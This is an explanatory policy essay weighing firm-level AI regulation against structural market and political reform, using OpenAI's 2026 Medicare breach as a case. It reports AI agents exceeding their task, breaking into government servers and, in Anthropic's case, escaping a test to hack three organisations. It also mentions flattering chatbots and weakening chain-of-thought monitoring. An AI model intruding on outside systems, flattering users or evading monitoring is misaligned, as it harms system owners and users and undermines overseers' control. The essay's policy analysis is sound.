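# Harms from AI Companies: Regulating the Firms or Reforming Market and Political Power

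## What the dispute is about

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes cause harm, and people who agree about the harm often disagree about what to change. Some want firm-level regulation, meaning binding rules specifically for AI developers on testing, disclosure, licensing, audits or liability. Others want structural reform, which means changing the conditions all firms work under, including market structure, ownership, campaign money and the supply of public alternatives. Each remedy usually goes with a view of what caused the harm. Rules for companies can seem the obvious answer if managers were careless, but they can seem to leave the cause in place if the market would have pushed any company into the same conduct.

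Most of the argument is about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 can support both diagnoses.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. (An agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser.) Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and ran it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server without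 an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and left a small test file behind. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Four weeks later, on 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff opened the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. Medicare was one of several targets. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists systems linked to four public bodies, including a state crime statistics bureau and a state health department.

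It is easy to argue that OpenAI was careless. It gave an agent with reduced safeguards access to the open internet, took up to eight weeks to notice what the agent had done, and then took four more to tell the victim. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI concedes that it should have handled its response better. Some Australian experts wanted the company prosecuted, according to the headline of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI rated two further incidents "critical" and took months to discover or disclose them. The growing number of known incidents is ambiguous evidence of carelessness, though, because a company that searches its records will find more incidents than one that does not. OpenAI was spending over US$500,000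 a day on its search, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

The rival explanation is racing, in which a company cuts safety effort because a competitor might otherwise get ahead. On this account, OpenAI trains and tests models quickly because its competitors do, and monitoring internal runs gets less effort as a result. The *Terms of Reference* issued by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) in September 2026 for an official review describes a "non-public" model that misbehaved during an internet research task, so this was not a case of a product rushed to market. Any market pressure must have acted earlier, on the pace of training and the effort put into monitoring, though that is an inference from how the industry works. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a different reason for the delay, telling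 a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the agencies.

### Two questions about cause

Two questions help separate the explanations. The swap question is whether another firm in the same position would have done the same. The conditions question is whether the same firm would have acted differently with other rivals, investors or laws.

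For the intrusion itself, the answer to the swap question is partly yes. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported that Anthropic, prompted by an earlier OpenAI disclosure, reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three in which its models had broken into outside organisations. None of the three targets had noticed. The circumstances differed from the Australian case. Anthropic's models were doing a hacking exercise run by an outside company, Irregular. They had been told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Still, two leading rivals both let agents with relaxed safeguards reach real systems, so it is hard to attribute the intrusion to one company's culture.

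The slow notification, however, looks like a difference between firms. OpenAI took four weeks just to get from an internal record to an email, while Anthropic went public little more than a week after the OpenAI disclosure that prompted its review. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI had billions of runs to search and Anthropic had far fewer.

There is less evidence on the conditions question. Kwon told the inquiry that the share of OpenAI's computing power used for alignment, or making models act as people intend, had "substantially increased" to a low double-digit percentage. If public exposure was the reason, OpenAI does respond to outside pressure. But a parliamentary summons is a different kind of pressure from a change in the market, and Kwon's remark doesn't show how OpenAI would behave with fewer rivals or more patient investors.

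The answers to the two questions can both be yes. Suppose that every developer, under present conditions, would have monitored its agents too lightly, and that every one of them would have monitored better if lapses cost it customers or money. Then OpenAI did what any rival would have done, and would also have acted differently in other surroundings. The possible combinations point to different sources of harm:

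| Would another firm have done the same? | Would this firm have acted differently under other conditions? | Likeliest source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Conditions that the firms share |
| Yes | No | Something common to all developers whatever their conditions, such as the limits of current technique |
| No | Yes | A firm that gives way to pressures its rivals resist |
| No | No | The firm itself: its leadership, habits or competence |

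The answer is a matter of degree and can differ between parts of the same incident, as it seems to for the Australian intrusion and the delay that followed.

Answering yes to both questions supports structural reform less than it appears to, because the law is one of the conditions developers work under. A duty to report incidents within days would change those conditions for every developer at once, and it is firm-level regulation. The company is also still responsible for what it did. The two answers mean only that replacing the managers, or punishing one company and leaving the rest alone, may not prevent the next case.

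The best way to reduce a harm may not be to address its cause. Australia's government cannot reorganise the American AI market, but it can make demands of companies whose agents reach Australian systems. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November 2026 ministers announced plans for a dedicated regulator that could penalise AI companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The official review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. A reporting duty would shorten the next delay whether carelessness or racing caused the last one. Better defences on the targeted systems would also help in either case. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", and patching servers protects them from criminals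 as well as stray agents.

A harm caused by one firm's choices may also be best remedied by changing the market. If a supplier treats its customers badly, for example, the most effective remedy may be to make it easy for them to leave. The choice of where to intervene should depend on who has the authority to act there, what the action costs, how many harms it reaches and how easily companies can get round it. The cause of a harm still matters because it affects how hard companies will try to get round a rule. If competition keeps pushing firms towards thin monitoring, they will look for the cheapest way to comply with any rule that demands more.

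### Kinds of harm

People blame AI companies for six kinds of harm, some of which seem easier to attribute to a particular firm than others.

Unsafe products look like the most firm-specific harm. One company trained the model, chose its safeguards and decided when it was ready, so it is the obvious party to hold to account. The Medicare agent belongs in this category even though it was not yet on sale. Misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm, looks partly firm-specific because the developer decides how hard the model is to abuse. Kwon warned the Australian inquiry that other people might do deliberately what OpenAI's agent had done by accident.

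Lost jobs and income seem harder to blame on any one AI company. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, imagine an AI assistant for a doctor. The doctor could use the time it saves to listen to patients, or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues. The employer makes that decision under pressure from its own market, and it hardly matters which developer supplied the software. Energy costs also look like a shared problem, because a power grid carries the demand of every data centre connected to it. Sanders and Schneier trace much of that demand to a commercial habit of constantly retraining models at the largest possible scale, which they say the technology does not require.

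The use of other people's content can be seen as a problem with particular firms or with the market. Developers train models on text and images whose owners may have neither given permission nor been paid. Each act of copying can be traced to a particular developer, yet Sanders and Schneier attribute the problem to incentives in a capitalist system. Their example of an alternative is Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built with public computing infrastructure and data they had checked for suitable licences. Apertus shows that a developer with different funding can work differently, but it is not a frontier model, so it does not show that a company could stay at the frontier on the same terms.

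Concentrated power is the least tied to any single firm of the six, since it concerns the position of a few companies relative to everyone else. In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argues for asking whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power", together with Microsoft's, is good for society. It considers debates over whether one AI system is good or bad the wrong focus.

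Sanders and Schneier class flattery, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, as a technological problem, but they also say that developers choose to train models that please. A company has a reason to make that choice if it would otherwise lose subscribers to a more agreeable rival. Flattery may therefore be common to the whole market, even where it looks like a defect in one product.

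### The companies and the AI supply chain

The AI supply chain has four layers. The bottom layer is chips. Nvidia designs most of the specialised processors that train and run large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The second layer is cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out capacity in their data centres. The third is models, which come from the frontier developers and from others such as Meta, Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) and China's DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Most people encounter AI only through the top layer, which consists of applications such as chatbots, coding assistants and office software.

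Although the layers are separate in principle, some companies operate in several of them. Google designs chips, runs a cloud business, trains models and sells office software. Microsoft has backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have backed Anthropic, so the newcomers to the model layer depend on established firms for money and computing capacity. The AI Now Institute takes this as evidence that the chatbot boom strengthened the position of the large technology companies.

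Such positions can give a company market power, the ability to set prices or terms without losing its customers to rivals. The AI Now Institute gives the example of cloud companies that automatically add AI features to their business customers' software and raise the price. Antitrust law (competition law, outside the United States) is the law against monopolisation, harmful mergers and agreements between competitors. One of the stronger structural remedies is structural separation, a rule that bars a company from owning two given layers of a supply chain. It could, for instance, stop a cloud provider from owning a frontier developer.

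Political power is a firm's ability to shape laws and their enforcement through money, access, expertise or dependence. The Medicare breach is a small example of dependence. Kwon agreed that the intrusion might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it, so the Australian government relied on the company for the facts it needed to judge the company. Critics fear that such reliance, if it goes far enough, leads to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated companies rather than the public. In the United States, much of the struggle over AI law concerns preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Much of the money in that struggle passes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

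### Four positions

Supporters of rules for firms argue that developers make the decisions that matter for safety, and that the law can govern those decisions directly, for example by requiring tests before release. Supporters of structural reform argue that companies will keep producing the same harms, and will weaken whatever rules they face, until someone changes the markets and politics around them. A third group wants both, arguing that rules take effect sooner and that structural change keeps companies from eroding them. A fourth group wants little of either. They expect competition, existing law and companies' concern for their reputations to correct most harms, and think that new rules or break-ups would do more harm by slowing progress than they would prevent.

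## The case for regulating AI firms directly

The case for firm-level regulation rests on four premises: a few identifiable developers create the most serious risks, outsiders can inspect what those developers do, governments can pass rules sooner than they can restructure an economy, and a rule that binds every developer removes the advantage of neglecting safety. The argument does not assume that AI companies are unusually careless. The fourth premise matters most in the dispute with structural reformers because, if it holds, firm-level regulation can counter racing between developers as well as carelessness.

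### A few firms that outsiders can inspect

Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count only five to ten American firms that do it. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), scaling up training takes scarce chips and a great deal of energy, so regulators can find these firms by tracking those resources. Supervising so few companies is also far easier than supervising everyone who uses their products.

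Developers keep records that an inspector could read. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by searching its own logs of agent runs, and an outsider with access could have searched the same logs. Models are harder to inspect. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. The second premise is therefore safest for questions about conduct, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or monitored its internal agents.

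Regulating AI firms may be faster than structural reform, but it may still be slow. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write the main regulations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office. A lawsuit to break up a large company can easily last several years. But Congress has to pass the bill first, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes radically.

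### How a rule can change a race

*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives as one reason to replace voluntary commitments with binding rules that they would reduce the competitive pressure to dismiss safety concerns. Suppose two developers are each about to release a model, and each could spend another month checking whether it helps people make biological weapons. If only one waits, it loses $200 million in sales to the other, but if both wait, neither loses ground. Neither can trust its rival to wait, so both release early, although both would have preferred that both run the tests. If a law requires the tests, the penalty for skipping them exceeds $200 million, and the companies expect to get caught, both will test and neither will fall behind.

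Voluntary commitments have not held up well. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, reports in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the top three developers all weakened or sidestepped their safety promises within about two years. Racing may explain these retreats, but a company may also drop a promise that turned out to be useless. Amodei says that in Anthropic's experience, most of the effort of complying with a rigid list of safety requirements can go to things that matter little.

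A rule must meet several conditions to change a race in this way, including having a large enough penalty. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fine is at most $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a month would cost at most about $30 million, far less than the developer in the example stood to lose by waiting. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which might matter more than the fine. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes penalties that grow with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

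The rule also has to bind every serious competitor. An American testing law does not bind a Chinese developer that trains and sells its models elsewhere, and American companies can cite that rival as a reason to hurry. Amodei proposes coordinating testing rules among democracies and denying advanced chips to their adversaries, which is a much larger undertaking than a testing law. Even if a rule binds everyone, companies will keep competing to be first with a model that passes. The rule sets a minimum for safety effort, but competition can still reduce any effort the rule does not measure.

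### The instruments

Disclosure is the lightest form of regulation. A developer publishes a safety framework, which explains how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them, and publishes test results when it releases a model. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared state and international rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation at their core. With disclosure alone, though, the company still tests its own models and decides what counts as a pass.

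The *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026) would require large developers to hire an auditor every year and give that auditor unredacted records. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The audit would check whether the developer followed its own published framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. To prevent this, the bill would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for what frameworks contain.

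Third-party testing allows outsiders to judge independently how dangerous a model is. Companies might respond by looking for the most lenient tester, a problem that Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". To prevent this, Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. A bad result also needs to have consequences, the most severe of which is blocking the model's release.

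Under a licensing system, developers cannot proceed until they have permission. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed such a system in 2025. Their bill would require developers of advanced models to submit the models' details to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment (Reason, 2025). A government can also license the testers instead of the models, as the FRONTIER Act would.

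Incident reporting covers failures that earlier checks missed. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, while Anthropic suggests 15 days. Whether the Medicare breach would have been reportable depends on how incidents are defined. Anthropic's list includes loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury, so the breach would probably not have qualified. The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" without that condition but does not define it. If the term covers an agent breaking into a government server, OpenAI would have had to report by about 15 August instead of emailing on 10 September. But the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department rather than to Australia, and the duty would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI documented the intrusion.

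Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it occurs. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and let the attorney general sue for damages if they did not. Liability can work without officials foreseeing the exact failure. But it is a weak deterrent against the worst harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

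### Amodei's proposal

Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear which dangers would appear or how to test for them, and that a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless work while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws instead. Amodei now thinks the risks have arrived and favours binding rules. He points to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much frontier models could threaten cybersecurity. He compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse a release.

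The testing would address four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under Anthropic's detailed version, a developer would test its own models for all four and publish a summary. At least every six months, it would also report on the risk remaining after its safeguards. An outside evaluator would then examine the unredacted report and the company's most capable models, and publish any disagreement. A government agency would review the record and could act if the developer had not completed the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the assessments showed a significant risk of catastrophe.

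The agency's remedies could include fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to go to court or forbidding it to act on its own view of the risk. The scheme is looser than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner must be certified before it carries passengers, but much of Anthropic's scheme reviews models "as deployed", and Anthropic presents the power to block as a set of options that lawmakers could adopt gradually.

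Amodei runs one of the companies that the rules would bind, so he has an interest in their design. He also acknowledges that testing would not address every problem. For lost jobs, he proposes separate measures, including wage insurance, tax incentives to keep staff and, if the losses are large and permanent, long-term income support. He worries that AI companies could become powerful enough to capture the state, and he proposes regulation and stronger internal checks, such as the independent trust that helps govern Anthropic. He does not propose breaking up companies or changing who owns them.

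### What the federal bills would require

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to publish a report when releasing it and notify the government of critical incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would also need a safety framework, an annual audit and a government registration. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The bill considers precautions adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass while still being quite dangerous.

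Under the bill, a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, with renewal only on new findings, and the developer could challenge an order in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds. This would limit a power the Trump administration already uses, since according to ARI (2026) it regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified.

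The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader discussion draft, Obernolte and Trahan (2026), *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the bill as one part of that draft. According to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026), which draws partly on reporting by Roll Call, the draft would subject the largest developers to binding federal audits and, in exchange, bar states from regulating how companies build AI for three years. States could still regulate how people use it. The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers a narrower range of subjects, stopping states from adding obligations on catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting.

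Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced AI development would stop until a new federal department had rules in place. Developers would then need approval before deploying their systems, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

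| | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer tests for four dangers and publishes results | The developer publishes a report, but needs no approval | The developer needs federal approval, once the pause ends |
| Power to stop a model | An agency acts on listed violations, possibly through a court | The Commerce Secretary issues temporary emergency orders | Permanent ban on superintelligence |
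| Heaviest penalty | Fines scaled to revenue and a ban on further releases | $10 million per violation per day, with criminal liability for wilful violations of an emergency order | 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |

These proposals treat automated AI research very differently. Anthropic would have developers test for it. Sanders and Casar list it among six "precursor" traits, any one of which would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors describe current models as able to automate research, so the bill would outlaw models that companies already have. The objection seems right given the bill's wording, though supporters of a pause may see outlawing those models as the bill's purpose.

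### Regulating models or regulating companies

Any regulation must define whom it covers. SB 1047 did so by the properties of a firm's models. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a later amendment added a cost of at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is the wrong kind of criterion. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power on each question, and o1-mini, a smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding. o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Anthropic accepted the same 10²⁶ threshold when it endorsed SB 53, a California disclosure law, but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

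Lawmakers would also struggle to decide in advance which training operations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs, or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. A company could arrange its work to stay just under the threshold. Basing regulation on dangerous abilities instead would be worse in one respect, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them.

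Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They compare frontier developers to banks rather than drug makers, because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, while a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. Some risks at a developer, such as a spy on the staff or poor protection for a valuable algorithm, likewise have little to do with any particular model. The Medicare breach supports their argument, since it involved an internal agent with reduced safeguards, which an inspection limited to products on sale would have missed.

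They also consider regulating uses of AI, which they find can burden far more people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions such as hiring. On their reading, a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

A spending trigger can miss developers that spend little but build dangerous models. Anthropic's framework applies only to developers that have a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending, so it would not cover a small company with a powerful model. The FRONTIER Act would cover that company if its model exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but would impose only the bill's lightest duties. The bill also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them,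 which could become a problem if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

### Objections

Critics on both left and right suspect that large AI companies ask for regulation because it will hurt smaller rivals more. A company with billions in revenue can pay for auditors and lawyers that a start-up cannot. High thresholds address much of this concern. Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the FRONTIER Act, says it covers only a "handful of companies" and leaves start-ups alone (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). But a threshold does not change who writes the rules. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's came out in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.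 Even a rule that exempts every start-up can benefit a large company if it replaces stricter state laws or requires only what the company already does.

Supporters of structural reform also object that careful companies can obey every safety rule and still do great harm. The FRONTIER Act illustrates this problem. It defines "catastrophic risk" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving weapons, unsupervised criminal conduct or loss of control. That definition excludes lost jobs, higher electricity prices, concentrated power, and the harm a flattering chatbot does to thousands of users one at a time. Firm-level regulation can be broader. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, for example, would also have the government collect data on damage to competition and labour markets. But collecting data does not restore lost competition,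 and the case for regulating developers directly is weak for harms of this kind.

A third objection is that an approval agency would delay useful products. Some of the best evidence comes from Amodei, who complains that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation and fears that this will delay medicines that AI helps discover. He also acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits. Even a one-year review would take longer than the time many AI models are in use, because developers now replace them within months.

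The strength of this objection depends on whether developers can release models before an agency acts. A slow agency would stop releases under the Sanders-Casar bill, which would require approval for any advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would let developers release models unless the Commerce Secretary intervened, so a slow agency would not hold up useful products, but some dangerous ones would reach the public before anyone had finished checking them. If ARI is right about the administration's current practice, developers already face delays without a new law, and a statute with published criteria and a right to go to court could make those delays shorter and more predictable.

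## The case for changing market and political power

A developer could obey every rule in the FRONTIER Act and still overcharge its customers, flatter its users and help elect legislators who want to repeal the Act. Supporters of structural reform explain such conduct in three ways, often without distinguishing them. The antimonopoly argument is that a few companies control things everyone else needs, so customers and rivals cannot make them behave better. The incentive argument is that the pursuit of profit steers AI towards harm, however many companies compete. The political argument is that powerful companies will weaken any rule that costs them money. The differences matter because more competition is the obvious remedy for monopoly but may worsen the effects of profit-seeking.

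### The antimonopoly argument

The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that a small oligopoly controls the technologies underneath the new AI applications that appear every day. Suppose a start-up sells a legal research tool that runs on a large developer's model. The developer can raise the price of access, copy the tool's best features or promote its own competing tool. The start-up has to accept this treatment because there are few other suppliers. If there were many, it could switch, and the fear of losing its business would restrain the developer.

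Narechania and Sitaraman think market structure may also contribute to biased models and poor privacy, presumably because a company whose users cannot leave has little reason to fix either problem. They worry about resilience too, since much of the economy could depend on a single supplier or location.

Narechania argued earlier that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and answering all customers' questions costs another $5 billion. One company could serve everyone for $6 billion, but two companies that split the customers would spend $7 billion, because each would have to train a model. A company with more users may also collect more data, which it can use to improve its model and attract more users.

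The AI Now Institute puts more weight on who controls access to customers. When the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) take the offer as a sign that AI start-ups cannot grow without the infrastructure of the large technology companies. The offer is weak evidence for this, because a company that can already reach its users may still want a better way to do so. ChatGPT has over 900 million users, according to Goldstein and Salib (2026) in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a direct reply to Narechania and Sitaraman.

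Rules for AI products can miss this kind of dependence. The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems largely by their use. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that regulators therefore concentrate on systems whose design the developer has already settled, and pay less attention to who controls the infrastructure.

### The incentive argument

In 2021 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested that people's fears about AI are mostly fears about capitalism. Sanders and Schneier quote the remark with approval, and their example of the doctor's AI assistant shows why competition between AI developers may not address the problem. If ten companies sold the assistant instead of one, the medical practice would pay less for it, but its managers would still decide whether the time saved went to existing patients or new ones. If rival practices took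 on more patients and cut their fees, the managers would find it hard not to do the same.

Sanders and Schneier also observe that developers have worked harder on some faults than on others. Models have become better at using the web and staying within their guardrails, but they still flatter people and answer confidently when they lack the knowledge to do so. One would expect this from companies that want to please customers, since people complain when a model fails at a task but may enjoy being told that they are right.

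More competition could make the flattery worse. A company with five close rivals may lose users if it tells them unwelcome truths, a risk that a secure monopoly doesn't face. But competition helps customers who want a blunt model and can recognise one, so the effect depends on what customers reward. It also depends on who the customers are. In the Jacobin article *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026), Nuno Teles expects employers to use AI to de-skill work and hold down pay unless workers fight to put it under public control. If Teles is right, a price war between developers would make AI cheaper for employers without helping their staff.

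Nick Couldry's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (Jacobin, 2026) applies the incentive argument to safety. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company was losing its ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing. He proposed pacing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, but did not call for a halt to development. He described such improvement as the only way to stay at the frontier. Couldry sees that reasoning as a symptom of building extremely powerful computers almost entirely for economic ends, and thinks conflict with human life is inevitable under those conditions.

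"Inevitable" is too strong. Three weeks later, as the Jacobin essay acknowledges, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release. Companies do sometimes give up sales for safety, although here public alarm may also have made a release look bad for business. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that profit-seeking companies will hold back less often than the public would want.

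### The political argument

Market power and political power can reinforce each other. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy*, summarises the economist Luigi Zingales's account of how this happens. A firm with market power has profits to spend on gaining political influence, and a motive to do so because it has a valuable position to protect. The influence helps it keep that position, which brings in profits it can spend on more influence.

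If this account is right, companies can still try to weaken a good AI law after it passes, by pressing for a smaller budget for the regulator, a narrower definition of a reportable incident or the preemption of stricter state laws. Narechania and Sitaraman reject the common advice to wait until the technology settles down, because waiting gives companies time to entrench themselves, which makes weak regulation, or none, more likely. Brennan and colleagues add that the industry has already persuaded many governments to see regulation as an obstacle to innovation.

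The political argument also creates a difficulty for structural reformers, because companies strong enough to gut a testing requirement are probably strong enough to stop a law that would break them up, and they have more reason to try. Reformers can reply that a break-up needs only one political victory, whereas a testing regime has to survive every later budget and election. This is a good reply for break-ups, but it doesn't help with structural reforms that need a permanent regulator, such as a duty to treat all customers equally.

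Reducing market power might not reduce political power much. A company without monopoly profits can still spend heavily on politics using investors' money. According to Brennan and colleagues, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion after losing $5 billion. If a court split one large developer into three, all three might still want the same weak safety law and fund the same trade association.

| | What it blames | Remedies that fit | Likely effect of more competition |
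|---|---|---|---|
| Antimonopoly argument | Suppliers that customers cannot leave | Structural separation, non-discrimination duties, interoperability, merger control | Less harm |
| Incentive argument | Profit as the goal | Public AI, public ownership | More harm wherever customers reward harmful conduct |
| Political argument | Firms' influence over law | Limits on political money, independent expertise in government | Unclear, since smaller firms may still share the same interests |

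### What each tool is for

**Structural separation** deals with suppliers that compete with their own customers. A cloud company that also sells AI models has a reason to give rival developers worse service or higher prices. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several forms of separation. Governments could bar cloud companies from the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build applications on. They could also require large technology companies to sell their cloud businesses, or stop chip designers from investing in AI developers.

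Separation can also remove competitors. Goldstein and Salib note that Google designs its own AI chips, which challenge what had been a near-monopoly for Nvidia. Strict separation of chips from the other layers would have prevented that. Large technology companies also invested in the start-ups that overtook Google in AI, so a ban on such investments might have protected Google.

**Non-discrimination duties** do not change who owns a company but require it to serve customers on equal terms. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* takes the regulation of railroads, telecommunications and utilities as its model. The duties target self-preferencing, such as when a cloud provider gives its own researchers first access to scarce chips. The AI Now Institute wants "bright-line" rules that forbid such conduct in advance, so that officials do not have to wait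 for harm and then prove it in court. Someone would still have to decide what counts as equal treatment when chips run short. The duties would also need an exception for customers who might misuse a model, and a dominant company could abuse that exception to turn away rivals.

**Interoperability** means that products from different companies work together. A business could then move its data, instructions and agents from one AI supplier to another without rebuilding them. This reduces lock-in, where customers stay with a supplier they dislike because leaving would cost too much. It also increases competition, which could lead to more flattery and other conduct that wins customers but harms them or third parties.

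**Merger control** stops companies from buying rivals that might otherwise have restrained them. The AI Now Institute wants closer scrutiny of partnerships as well as mergers. A cloud company that gives a developer money and computing capacity can gain considerable influence over it without buying it.

**Public AI** means models or computing capacity that a government funds or runs for public benefit. Narechania and Sitaraman count "public options" among the antimonopoly tools because they would give customers who dislike the private suppliers an alternative. Public AI also addresses the incentive argument, because a public developer can build unprofitable things. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market for such tools. The Swiss model Apertus is a larger example,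 but a public developer would need far more money to match frontier models.

**Taxes on AI gains** target inequality but would do little to change what companies build. Suppose a chatbot that flatters its users earns $100 million in profit and an honest one earns $80 million. A 50 percent tax on profits leaves $50 million and $40 million, so the flattering chatbot is still more profitable. A tax on flattery itself could make the honest chatbot more profitable, but tax officials would have to measure flattery.

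**Public ownership** goes further, because it could replace profit as the goal. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* calls taxing windfalls and nationalising leading firms familiar socialist reflexes, and questions whether they go far enough. Nationalisation would give whoever runs the government control of the most capable models. People who object to any concentration of power may find that worse than the present arrangement.

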